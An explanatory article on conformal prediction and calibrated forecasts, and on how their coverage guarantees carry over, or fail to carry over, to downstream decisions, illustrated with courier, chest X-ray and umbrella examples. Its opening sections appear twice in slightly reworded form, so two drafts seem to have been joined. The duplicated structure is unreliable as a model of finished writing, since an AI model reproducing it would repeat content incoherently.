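# Calibrated uncertainty in downstream decisions: when guarantees hold and when they fail

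## What a coverage or calibration guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single guess with a prediction set, a set of possible outcomes, and guarantees how often that set contains the true one. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it in the late 1990s, and it is now a common way to quantify a machine-learning model's uncertainty. The probability that the set contains the true outcome is its coverage. The user chooses a target coverage of 1−α, where α is the allowed miss rate, so the target is 90% when α = 0.1.

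The guarantee is appealing largely because it assumes so little. The model can be a straight line or a huge neural network, and it can be inaccurate. But people usually want a prediction in order to act on it. A doctor uses it to decide which tests to order, and a robot's planner uses it to pick a path. The guarantee covers only the prediction, and extending it to the decision takes several more assumptions, which are easy to make without noticing.

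### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction is the version most people use, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents it in general form. Suppose a courier firm has a model that forecasts delivery times in minutes. The firm wants 90% coverage and has kept back 99 past deliveries, called the calibration cases, that were not used to train the model.

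The firm first chooses a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly an outcome fits the prediction. The obvious choice here is the absolute error, so a delivery that took 47 minutes against a forecast of 40 has a score of 7. The firm computes the scores for all 99 calibration cases and sorts them from smallest to largest. With n calibration cases, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this is 12 minutes.

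For a new delivery, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at most the threshold. If the model forecasts 40 minutes, the set runs from 28 to 52.

The same recipe works for labels. If a model assigns each possible diagnosis a probability, the score can be the negative of that probability, and the set then contains every diagnosis whose probability meets a cutoff. The coverage guarantee holds whichever score is used, but the choice strongly affects how useful the sets are. Absolute error gives every delivery an interval of the same width, while dividing the error by an estimate of each route's noise gives wider intervals on the erratic routes. Even a very poor model gets 90% coverage, but its sets are enormous. If the firm had only eight calibration cases, the formula would set the cutoff at the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to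 contain every possible outcome.

### Why the set covers

The proof needs one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pool. Ninety-nine deliveries on quiet January roads and a new one in the Christmas rush are not exchangeable, and guaranteeing coverage when the data change like this requires other methods.

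Call the calibration scores S₁ to S₉₉, and let S₁₀₀ be the score of the new delivery at its true time, which nobody knows yet. The firm fixed its scoring rule before it looked at the calibration cases, so the rule treats all 100 deliveries alike and the 100 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, S₁₀₀ has probability 1/100 of holding each rank, from smallest to largest.

The set contains the true time exactly when S₁₀₀ is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If so, at most 89 calibration scores lie below S₁₀₀, so its rank among all 100 scores is 90 or lower. Otherwise, at least 90 lie below it, so its rank is 91 or higher. The set therefore contains the true time exactly when S₁₀₀ has one of the 90 lowest ranks, which has probability 90/100.

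For other sample sizes, the same argument gives coverage of ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only increase coverage.

The guarantee doesn't require an accurate model, but it does require a scoring rule that is fixed without using the calibration cases. This requirement is easier to violate than it looks. Most practitioners know not to train the model on those cases, which would make their scores too small. But the guarantee is also void if the firm has two finished models and keeps whichever had the lower error on the same 99 deliveries, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in an exercise.

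### Three readings of "90% coverage"

The probability in the proof is taken over both the draw of the 99 calibration cases and the draw of the new one. If a thousand courier firms each collected their own 99 cases, computed their own threshold and then made one more delivery, about 900 of those deliveries would fall inside their intervals. The theorem guarantees this marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all cases.

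A real firm has one calibration sample and will use the resulting threshold on thousands of deliveries. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) stresses that realised coverage, usually called calibration-conditional coverage, varies from one calibration draw to another but is fixed once calibration is over. The firm doesn't know its own realised coverage, but it can work out the distribution. If the cases are independent draws and scores never tie, the scores' percentiles in the whole population of deliveries are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and realised coverage is the 90th smallest of the 99 percentiles. It therefore follows a Beta(90,10) distribution, with mean 0.9, variance α(1−α)/(n+2) = 0.09/101 and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

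About 46% of calibration samples leave the firm with less than 90% coverage, and about 6% leave it with less than 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration samples. The lower tail of that distribution determines how often someone draws a bad calibration sample.

More data reduces the standard deviation, to just under one point with 999 cases. A stricter threshold also helps. If the firm uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, the chance that its coverage falls below 90% drops to about 2.5%, but its intervals get wider. The guarantee then involves two probabilities, as the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. With high probability over the calibration draw, the set has a high probability of covering a new case.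 *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) credits the result for split conformal prediction to a 2012 paper by Vovk. The result requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the calibration scores settle near their population values.

I suspect most people would find both readings disappointing, because they want a probability for the case in front of them.

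## What a coverage or calibration guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single guess with a set of possible outcomes, called a prediction set, and guarantees how often that set contains the true outcome. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s, and it is now a common way to quantify the uncertainty of a machine-learning model. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true outcome. The user picks a target coverage of 1−α, where α is the allowed miss rate, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%.

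The guarantee is appealing largely because it assumes so little. The model can be a straight line or a huge neural network, and it can be a bad one. But people usually want a prediction so they can make a decision, such as which tests to order for a patient or which path a robot should take. The guarantee covers the prediction, and extending it to the decision takes several more assumptions, which are easy to make without noticing.

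### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Most people use the version called split conformal prediction, which the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents in general form. Suppose a courier firm has a model that forecasts delivery times in minutes, and the firm wants 90% coverage. It has kept 99 past deliveries out of the model's training to serve as calibration cases.

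The firm first chooses a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly an outcome fits the prediction. The obvious choice here is the absolute error, so a delivery that took 47 minutes against a forecast of 40 scores 7. The firm computes this score for all 99 calibration cases and sorts them from smallest to largest. With n calibration cases, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. In this example, it is 12 minutes.

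For a new delivery, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at most the threshold. If the model forecasts 40 minutes, the set runs from 28 to 52 minutes.

The same method works for labels. If a model assigns each possible diagnosis a probability, the score can be minus that probability, and the set then contains every diagnosis whose probability is at or above a cutoff. The choice of score doesn't affect the coverage guarantee, but it strongly affects how useful the sets are. Absolute error gives every delivery an interval of the same width, while dividing the error by an estimate of how noisy each route is gives wider intervals on the erratic routes. Even a very inaccurate model's sets have 90% coverage, but they are enormous. If the firm had only eight calibration cases, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to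 contain every possible outcome.

### Why the set covers

The proof needs one assumption about the data, called exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution and random draws without replacement from a finite pool both satisfy it. Ninety-nine deliveries on quiet January roads and a new one in the Christmas rush are not exchangeable, and guaranteeing coverage when the data change like this requires other methods.

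Let S₁ to S₉₉ be the calibration scores and S₁₀₀ the score of the new delivery at its true time, which nobody knows yet. The firm fixed its scoring rule before it looked at the calibration cases, so the same rule applies to all 100 deliveries and the 100 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, S₁₀₀ has probability 1/100 of taking each rank, from smallest to largest.

The set contains the true time exactly when S₁₀₀ is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores. That happens exactly when at most 89 calibration scores lie below S₁₀₀, which means S₁₀₀ has one of the 90 lowest ranks among all 100 scores. The probability of that is 90/100.

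For other sample sizes, as long as the threshold exists, the same argument gives coverage of ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1), which is between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only increase coverage.

The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but it does require a fixed scoring rule, and this requirement is easier to violate than it looks. Most practitioners know not to train the model on the calibration cases, because that would make those cases' scores too small. But Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in an exercise that the firm would also void the guarantee just by choosing between two finished models based on which had the lower error on those same 99 deliveries.

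### Three readings of "90% coverage"

The probability in the proof is taken over the draw of both the 99 calibration cases and the new case. If a thousand courier firms each collected their own 99 cases, computed their own threshold and then made one more delivery, about 900 of those thousand delivery times would fall inside their intervals. The proof establishes this marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all cases.

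A real firm has one calibration sample and will use the resulting threshold on thousands of deliveries. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) stresses that the firm's realised coverage, called calibration-conditional coverage, varies from one calibration draw to another but is fixed once calibration is over. The firm doesn't know its value but can know its probability distribution. If the cases are independent draws and scores never tie, each score's percentile in the whole population of deliveries is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and realised coverage is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration percentiles. It therefore follows a Beta(90,10) distribution, with mean 0.9 and variance α(1−α)/(n+2) = 0.09/101, which gives a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

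About 46% of calibration samples leave the firm with less than 90% coverage, and about 6% leave it with less than 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the average coverage across calibration samples. The lower tail of the distribution determines how often a sample gives coverage well below that average.

More data makes coverage vary less. With 999 cases, its standard deviation falls to just under one percentage point. A stricter threshold also helps. If the firm uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, the chance that coverage is below 90% drops to about 2.5%, but the intervals are wider. The guarantee then involves two probabilities, as the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. With high probability over the calibration draw, the set has a high probability of covering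 a new case. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) attributes the result for split conformal prediction to a 2012 paper by Vovk. The result requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the calibration scores settle near their population values.

A patient usually wants a probability for their own case, which a conformal guarantee does not provide. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) imagine a patient, John Smith, who has one of four diseases, and a conformal predictor that returns the set {B, D} at the 95% level. They interpret this as a 95% probability that he has B or D. But the 95% is an average over calibration samples and patients, and the chance for patients like John Smith could be far lower. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025)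 cites applied papers that make the same mistake by describing conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

Marginal coverage can be much higher than coverage on hard cases. If 80% of cases are easy and the sets always cover them, while the other 20% are hard and the sets cover half of those, marginal coverage is 80% + 10% = 90%. The 90% guarantee holds even though coverage on hard cases is only 50%. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) is motivated by the concern that sets can reach 90% by covering only the straightforward cases.

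Without strong assumptions, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input, known as input-conditional coverage, at least when inputs vary continuously. For any input x and any absurd outcome y, such as a delivery time of forty years, there is a possible world identical to ours except that this exact pair turns up with some tiny probability ε. The guarantee must hold in that world too, so at input x the method must include forty years with probability at least 90%. But a sample of n cases from that world differs from an ordinary sample with probability at most nε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. The method must therefore include forty years at least 90% of the time in the ordinary world as well. The same argument applies to every other outcome, and Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that such a method would return an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time,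 which is no better than ignoring the data and returning every possible outcome 90% of the time.

As a workable compromise, the firm can sort deliveries into groups in advance, such as city and rural, and compute a separate threshold for each. Coverage then holds within each group, but at α = 0.1, any group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets prediction sets that contain every possible value.

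### Calibrated probabilities and risk control

Many systems output a probability instead of a prediction set. These probabilities are calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, the event happens a fraction p of the time. For a forecast f(X) of a yes-or-no event Y, this means P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X). Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on 50 days. If it rains on 38 of those days, the forecasts are about right, but if it rains on only 20, nobody should trust them.

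Calibration, too, is a guarantee about averages. A forecaster who gives the yearly base rate of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. When forecasts vary continuously, a finite sample can't show that the calibration error is close to zero without further assumptions. It can show this for forecasts grouped into bins, but that is a weaker property.

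One way to turn probabilities into a prediction set is to add labels, from most to least likely, until their probabilities add up to 1−α. A model that gives disease B 75% and disease D 20% would return {B, D} at the 95% level. These sets have the right coverage if the probabilities are calibrated across all labels at once, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) says this result has little practical relevance because such complete calibration is often unrealistic to expect.

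Sets have a limitation of their own, which is that a miss is a crude measure of harm. A model that outlines polyps in images of the gut will hardly ever get every pixel, and the doctor cares how much of the polyp it missed. Risk control is a guarantee that the expected value of a chosen loss, and not only the miss rate, stays below a set level. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that needs only a small change to the recipe above. Let λ be a dial that makes the output more cautious as it rises, for instance by marking more pixels as polyp. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss over the n calibration cases, and let B be the largest loss possible. The method sets the dial to

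λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the new case is at most α if the cases are exchangeable, raising λ never increases the loss on any case and can always bring it down to α, and a technical continuity condition holds. The term B/(n+1) amounts to assuming that the new case will suffer the worst possible loss, so λ̂ is at least as cautious as the value someone would choose if they could see all n+1 losses. At that value, exchangeability makes the new case's expected loss equal to the expected average loss over all n+1 cases, which is at most α.

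The courier's threshold is a special case. Let the loss be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, with n = 99 and α = 0.1. The condition becomes R̂(λ) ≤ 9/99, so the firm may miss at most nine of its 99 calibration cases, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

In the polyp experiment, the researchers calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on 781 and aimed to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean miss rate was 9.87%, which met the target, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. But a system that outlined nine polyps perfectly and missed the tenth entirely would also meet the target, because its average would be 10%.

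The proof relies on the condition that more caution never increases the loss. This condition fails when the loss penalizes false alarms as well as misses, as it does in many real decisions. For losses that violate the condition, the same researchers construct an example in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) partly recovers the guarantee. It shows that the proof uses the condition only to make the choice of λ stable, and that other stable procedures can replace it, with a guarantee that depends on how stable they are.

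### From the prediction to the decision

In the courier example, the interval for a new delivery runs from 28 to 52 minutes. A customer needs the parcel within 60 minutes, and the dispatcher promises to deliver it in time. The natural argument that this promise is safe with probability 90% has six premises.

1. The set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1−α.
2. The new case resembles the calibration cases, in the sense of exchangeability.
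3. The decision uses the set in a way that coverage protects. Here it does, because every time in the interval meets the deadline.
4. Nobody singled the case out. The dispatcher did not look through a hundred intervals and make promises only on the ones that looked good.
5. One prediction settles the matter. The parcel does not go through five depots, each with its own interval.
6. Acting does not change the outcome under prediction. The driver takes the same route at the same speed whether or not the dispatcher has promised anything.

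Conclusion: the decision is safe with probability at least 1−α.

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage if the data are exchangeable. The later premises concern how people or machines use the set, and they can fail even when the predictor has the promised coverage. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) examines a decision maker with a separate prediction set for the outcome of each available action. Even if each set has 90% coverage, the outcome of the chosen action can fall outside its set more than 10% of the time, because the choice depends on the sets.

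## Acting on the worst case in a prediction set

The dispatcher in the courier example could safely promise delivery within 60 minutes because every time in the interval met the deadline. In most decisions, no single action is ideal for every possibility in the set. A doctor who has narrowed an illness down to pneumonia or COVID-19, for example, has no treatment that is ideal for both. One cautious way to choose is to find the worst outcome in the set for each action and take the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The actual outcome will then be no worse than that worst case with at least the set's coverage probability. A robot's planner uses the same idea when it keeps clear of every position in a pedestrian's prediction set.

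### The max-min rule

Let the utility u(a, y) measure how good action a is for the decision maker when the outcome is y. Given a prediction set C, the max-min rule chooses the action whose worst-case utility over the outcomes in C is highest. Let v(C) be that worst-case utility.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, use these utilities for a patient who has had a chest X-ray:

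| Action | If healthy | If pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| More testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

If the set is {pneumonia, COVID-19}, the worst case is 0 for no action, 3 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine and 7 for testing. The rule therefore selects testing, and v(C) = 7.

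If the set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1−α, then the decision maker gets a utility of at least v(C) with probability at least 1−α. This is because whenever the set contains the true outcome, the chosen action's utility can't be lower than its utility at the worst outcome in the set, which is v(C). The utility may also reach v(C) when the set misses the true outcome. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives essentially this proof.

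The proof does not require the chosen action to be the best one. In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) prove the same lemma for confidence sets, which are ranges for an unknown parameter, and state it for any action. An action's worst case over the set is a valid certificate, meaning a level that the result meets with probability at least 1−α. The max-min rule picks the action with the best certificate. A doctor can look at the set, compare all four actions and change her mind without weakening the guarantee, because all four certificates hold whenever the set contains the true outcome.

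The certificate can still hold when the prediction set misses the true label. In the example, the set excludes both lung opacity and healthy. Testing yields 10 if the patient has a lung opacity, so the certificate of 7 holds, but only 4 if the patient is healthy, so it fails.

### What an agent loses by seeing only the set

The rule reduces the model's probabilities to a list of outcomes, then assumes the worst outcome on that list. Kiyani and colleagues show that for one kind of agent, neither step has to make decisions worse.

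Their agent cares about a quantile of utility, the level it can count on with probability 1−α, which people in finance call value at risk. Formally, the agent chooses a policy a(x), which maps what it observes to an action, and a certificate ν(x). It wants the average certificate to be as high as possible, subject to

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1−α.

Suppose first that this agent knows only the prediction set and its coverage level. For any policy, some distribution consistent with that coverage always produces the worst outcome in the set for the action taken. No policy can therefore guarantee more than the max-min rule does. This result justifies the rule only for an agent with no other information. A human who sees the same set may act on it quite differently.

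The stronger result is that, with the right prediction sets, the max-min rule does as well as the best policy and certificate that anyone could find with full knowledge of the data distribution. Let a be that policy and ν its certificate, and let C(x) contain every outcome y for which u(a(x), y) is at least ν(x). The true outcome lies in C(x) exactly when the certificate holds, so these sets have coverage of at least 1−α. Within C(x), the action a(x) never yields less than ν(x), so the max-min rule's value is at least ν(x) too. (If C(x) is empty, we can add an outcome that allows the highest possible utility.) Andrews and Chen independently found the same argument for confidence sets, and concluded that for any certified decision, some max-min decision does at least as well.

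The theorem is a bit less surprising given that its proof builds the sets to encode the optimal policy. It doesn't extend to off-the-shelf conformal sets, which in general lose something. An agent that instead maximizes expected utility needs the probabilities, not just a set, as Simeone explains.

### Building sets for a particular decision

To get good sets in practice, Kiyani and colleagues start from a model that gives each outcome a probability. Suppose the model gives a patient a 60% chance of pneumonia, 30% of COVID-19, 8% of being healthy and 2% of lung opacity. For any coverage level t, the method finds the highest utility that each action reaches with probability at least t. It then picks the action for which this utility is greatest, and the set contains every outcome where that action yields at least that utility.

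At t = 60%, antibiotics are best. They yield 10 if the patient has pneumonia, so the set is {pneumonia} and the certificate is 10. At t = 90%, testing is best with a certificate of 7, and the set is {pneumonia, COVID-19, lung opacity}. Lung opacity is included despite its 2% probability because testing is an excellent response to it, so adding it doesn't lower the certificate. A conventional set adds outcomes in order of probability, so it would include the healthy case before lung opacity, which would lower testing's certificate to 4.

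The method next chooses each patient's coverage t, which can vary because only the average has to reach 1−α. It applies the same weight β to every patient's coverage and gives each patient the t that maximizes certificate + βt. For this patient, raising coverage from 60% to 92% lowers the certificate by 3 points, which is worthwhile if β exceeds 3/0.32, or about 9.4. Covering the healthy case as well lowers the certificate by another 3 points but adds only 8 percentage points of coverage, so it requires a β above 3/0.08, or 37.5.

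The model's probabilities may be wrong, so the last step calibrates β on held-out cases. For each candidate outcome of the new case, the algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), treats the candidate as true and finds the smallest β at which the sets cover at least 1−α of all n+1 cases. It keeps the candidate if the new case's set at that β contains it. Exchangeability then gives coverage of 1−α, and the lemma turns this into a guarantee on utility that holds even if the model is bad, although the certificates will then be low.

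Andrews and Chen point out that decision makers with different aims, including aims the analyst doesn't know about, can each work out a certificate from the same set. They can still do so with a RAC set, but their certificates may be weaker because the set is tailored to someone else's utilities.

### How well it works

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public database of chest X-rays, using the utilities in the table above. They drafted these utilities with ChatGPT as a proof of concept. They fine-tuned an image classifier on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%. They mainly compared RAC with a policy that calibrates the model's probabilities and then maximizes expected utility.

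That policy had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. At α = 0.02, RAC did so for less than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, recommending a film that the user would rate y stars had utility y−3, and not recommending it had utility 0. At α = 0.05, RAC made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users had rated one or two stars, but its average utility was 15% lower. It also had higher certificates and higher average utility than the other methods based on prediction sets.

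I wouldn't read too much into the 60% figure. With these utilities, taking no action has a higher expected utility than testing only if the patient has at least a 54% chance of being healthy. The classifier must therefore have given most of those COVID-19 patients a calibrated probability that high, and a better classifier would presumably have narrowed the gap.

Another problem is that the guarantee averages over actions. Suppose α = 0.05 and a policy recommends testing for 900 patients and surgery for 100. If the certificate fails for 18 of the tested patients and 32 of the surgical ones, the policy meets its target with 50 failures in 1,000. But a patient about to have surgery faces a 32% chance that the certificate fails.

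In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) require coverage of 1−α among the cases that lead to each action. This is harder than guaranteeing coverage for groups fixed in advance, because changing the sets changes which patients get which action. Their algorithm replaces the single parameter β with a separate one for each action and calibrates them together. On the X-ray task at α = 0.05, RAC's miss rate varied across actions, and RAC never chose quarantine. The new method met the target for every action and chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients. The average set grew only from 3.252 to 3.373 labels, but there were only four possible labels, so both methods ruled out very little.

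Under the stronger guarantee, good action-conditional sets still give a valid policy, but Zhu and colleagues can no longer show that the best policy always comes from such sets. For example, a specialized treatment might be excellent for a few easy patients and harmful to others. A policy with full knowledge could reserve it for the easy patients, while the set-based method may have to use a safe default for patients near the boundary between the two groups.

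### When the rare outcome is a disaster

Even a perfectly valid certificate can lead to a terrible decision. Suppose that outcomes A and B together have probability 0.9 and C has probability 0.1. The prediction set is {A, B}, which has exactly 90% coverage. A doctor can choose between two treatments:

| Treatment | Utility if A | Utility if B | Utility if C | Worst case in the set | Expected utility |
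|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Aggressive | 8 | 8 | −100 | 8 | −2.8 |

The max-min rule picks the aggressive treatment. Its certificate of 8 holds 90% of the time, as the lemma guarantees, but its expected utility is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8, against 5.4 for the cautious treatment. Replacing −100 with minus a million wouldn't change the choice, because the max-min calculation doesn't include C. An agent that cares only about the 90% level should be happy with this choice, but I doubt that many patients would be.

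Lowering α helps here, but crudely. At α = 0.05 the set has to include C, so the rule switches to the cautious treatment, with a certificate of 0. The decision depends on whether C's probability is above or below α, and the choice of α reflects how bad C is only if the person setting it takes that into account.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, deal with the problem by bounding expected loss. For an action a, let in(a) be the largest loss over outcomes in the set and out(a) the largest loss over outcomes outside it. If the set has coverage of at least 1−α, the worst possible expected loss is

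in(a) + α · max(out(a) − in(a), 0).

For the proof, suppose an adversary chooses the probabilities and puts probability q on the set. The expected loss is then at most q · in(a) + (1−q) · out(a). This is linear in q, so its maximum is at one end of the permitted range, q = 1 or q = 1−α. The adversary can reach that maximum by putting probability q on the worst outcome inside the set and any remaining probability on the worst outcome outside it.

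In the treatment example, if loss is defined as 8 minus utility, the cautious treatment has a loss of 2 inside the set and 8 outside, so its bound is 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6. The aggressive treatment has a loss of 0 inside and 108 outside, so its bound is 10.8. Minimizing the bound therefore selects the cautious treatment. The aggressive treatment would have the lower bound only if its utility under C were better than −18.

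Wang and Dobriban also build sets to suit this rule. Their algorithm, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP), follows the same steps as RAC, but when comparing actions at coverage t, it adds 1−t times the largest loss each action could ever cause.

They reran the X-ray experiment over 20 random splits. With the original utilities turned into losses, ROCP and RAC had similar worst-case bounds. ROCP's average loss was slightly higher, but it less often made the critical mistake of choosing the worst possible action for a seriously ill patient. They then multiplied the losses from severe mismatches by ten, so that the loss for sending home a patient with pneumonia was 100 instead of 10. RAC's average loss rose sharply as α increased, while ROCP's stayed stable and its critical mistakes almost disappeared. Even with ordinary conformal sets, switching from the max-min rule to the new rule lowered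 the average loss once α reached 0.05. In a toy driving task built from road photographs, RAC's average loss began to rise at an α of only about 0.03.

These experiments support the method better than the theory does. The optimality theorem assumes that the set has coverage of at least 1−α for every input, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average across inputs. If coverage for the doctor's patient is only 60%, the cautious treatment's expected utility is 3.6, below the 5.4 that the formula implies.

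Average coverage alone still gives some protection. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the decision maker has a default action with known loss c. Andrews and Chen show that if she accepts a recommendation only when its certified loss is at most c, her expected loss is at most c + α(1−c), where the second term bounds the expected extra loss from false certificates. This bound is weak when the worst outcome is far worse than the default. With a default that always yields utility 5 and a possible disaster of −100, the bound at α = 0.1 allows an expected utility as low as 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5.

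For losses with no upper limit, Andrews and Chen propose another kind of certificate, R, for which the expected ratio of loss to R is at most 1. The chance of a loss at least k times R is then at most 1/k. An analyst can't get a low certificate by ignoring catastrophic losses in the last 10% of cases, because a large enough loss there would push the expected ratio above 1.

### When the action changes the outcome

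So far, the doctor's choice has not affected which illness the patient has. But whether the patient recovers depends on the treatment, so if recovery is the outcome, each treatment needs its own prediction set. The max-min rule extends easily to this case. It finds the worst outcome in each action's set and chooses the action whose worst outcome is best, but it is much less obvious what coverage should mean here.

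The simplest requirement is that each action's set covers that action's outcome with probability 1−α. Even when this holds, the set for the chosen action can miss the outcome every time. Suppose there are ten treatments, and each one's sets cover the outcome for 90% of patients. For the other 10%, who are different patients for each treatment, the sets are far too optimistic and miss the outcome. Every patient then has exactly one treatment with a falsely optimistic set, and the max-min rule always picks that treatment. This couldn't happen with a single set for all actions, because no action could have a more optimistic set than another.

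Raising each treatment's coverage to 99% would fix the example, because at most 10% of patients could have any false set. But sets that wide tend to give poor certificates. One could instead require universal coverage, which means that for every policy, the set for the action taken covers the resulting outcome with probability 1−α.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* shows that the max-min rule needs only a weaker condition, called policy-coupled coverage. The set for the action the rule picks must contain that action's outcome with probability at least 1−α. The lemma's proof then works as before. The paper also proves that if this is all the decision maker knows, no other policy has a better worst-case certificate. The definition is circular, because the sets determine the action and the action determines which set has to cover.

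The universal requirement is much stronger, but it doesn't lower the certificates if the sets are optimal. We can take the best policy-coupled sets and rebuild every action's set so that it has the same coverage for a given patient as the chosen action's set had. Every policy then has enough coverage. The certificates can't fall, because the chosen action is still available with a set at least as good, and they can't rise, because the original sets were the best possible.

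To construct such sets from data, the paper avoids the circularity by fixing the policy first. It assumes a log of past cases, each with an action and its outcome, and splits the log into three parts. The procedure fits a model of outcomes under each action on the first part and uses the second to choose a policy. It then calibrates the sets on cases in the third part where the logged action matches the policy's choice, adjusting the sets only in ways that leave the policy unchanged. Actions that were common in the log would be overrepresented among these matches, so the procedure weights each case by one over the probability of its logged action. The final sets have policy-coupled coverage for any finite sample if those probabilities are known, but errors can weaken the guarantee if the analyst has to estimate them.

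The real-data test used a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, two thirds of whom were randomly assigned to receive an email. A matching customer who got an email therefore had weight 1.5, and one who didn't had weight 3. The outcome was whether the customer visited the website. An email followed by a visit had utility 0.90, an email without a visit 0.10, no email and no visit 0.40, and a visit without an email 0.25.

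The new method stayed close to its target coverage and had higher average certificates than RAC, which used one set for both actions. At small α, it more often ruled out a visit for customers it didn't email, which raised their certificate from 0.25 to 0.40. At larger α, more customers had a set after an email that contained only a visit, which gave them a certificate of 0.90. Certificates measure promised utility, so this comparison doesn't directly establish that the emails did better.

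RAC's coverage was above the target in this experiment but slightly below it in a simulation with three actions. So ignoring the effect of the action can make the guarantee either too conservative or false, and you can't tell which from a log of past outcomes that doesn't record the actions.

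## Acting on calibrated probabilities

Someone who wants the best average result rather than the best worst case usually assumes that the stated probabilities are right and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Economists call this best-responding to the forecast.

Suppose a commuter loses 0.3 units of utility by carrying an umbrella and 1 unit by getting wet. If the chance of rain is p, she loses p units on average by leaving the umbrella at home, so she carries it whenever the forecast is above 30%. Her neighbour minds both mistakes equally. He gets utility 1 if he carries an umbrella on a wet day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise, so he carries it at 50% or above. Software often uses thresholds like these too. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of models that choose among given options, notes that people apply thresholds to these models' probabilities.

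### Why calibrated forecasts are safe to act on

Swap regret is how much a decision maker could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another one chosen in hindsight, such as leaving the umbrella at home on every day she carried it. If a is the action she takes and U(a, Y) is her utility when the outcome is Y, then

swap regret = max over σ of E[U(σ(a), Y) − U(a, Y)],

where σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action.

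Forecasts of a yes-or-no event are perfectly calibrated if and only if best-responding to them has zero swap regret in every decision problem. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits this equivalence to a 1997 paper by Foster and Vohra.

If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on a fraction p of the days with forecast p, so the best action for probability p is also the best single action for those days. This is true for every p, so no replacement rule can do better.

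Suppose the forecasts are not calibrated, and let q(p) be the actual frequency of rain when the forecast is p. Take a decision problem in which the action a is a number between 0 and 1 and the utility is 1 − (a − Y)². The best response to a forecast of p is a = p, but playing q(p) instead gains E[(p − q(p))²] on average. This gain is positive because p and q(p) differ on some share of the days. So acting on the forecasts has positive swap regret in at least one decision problem.

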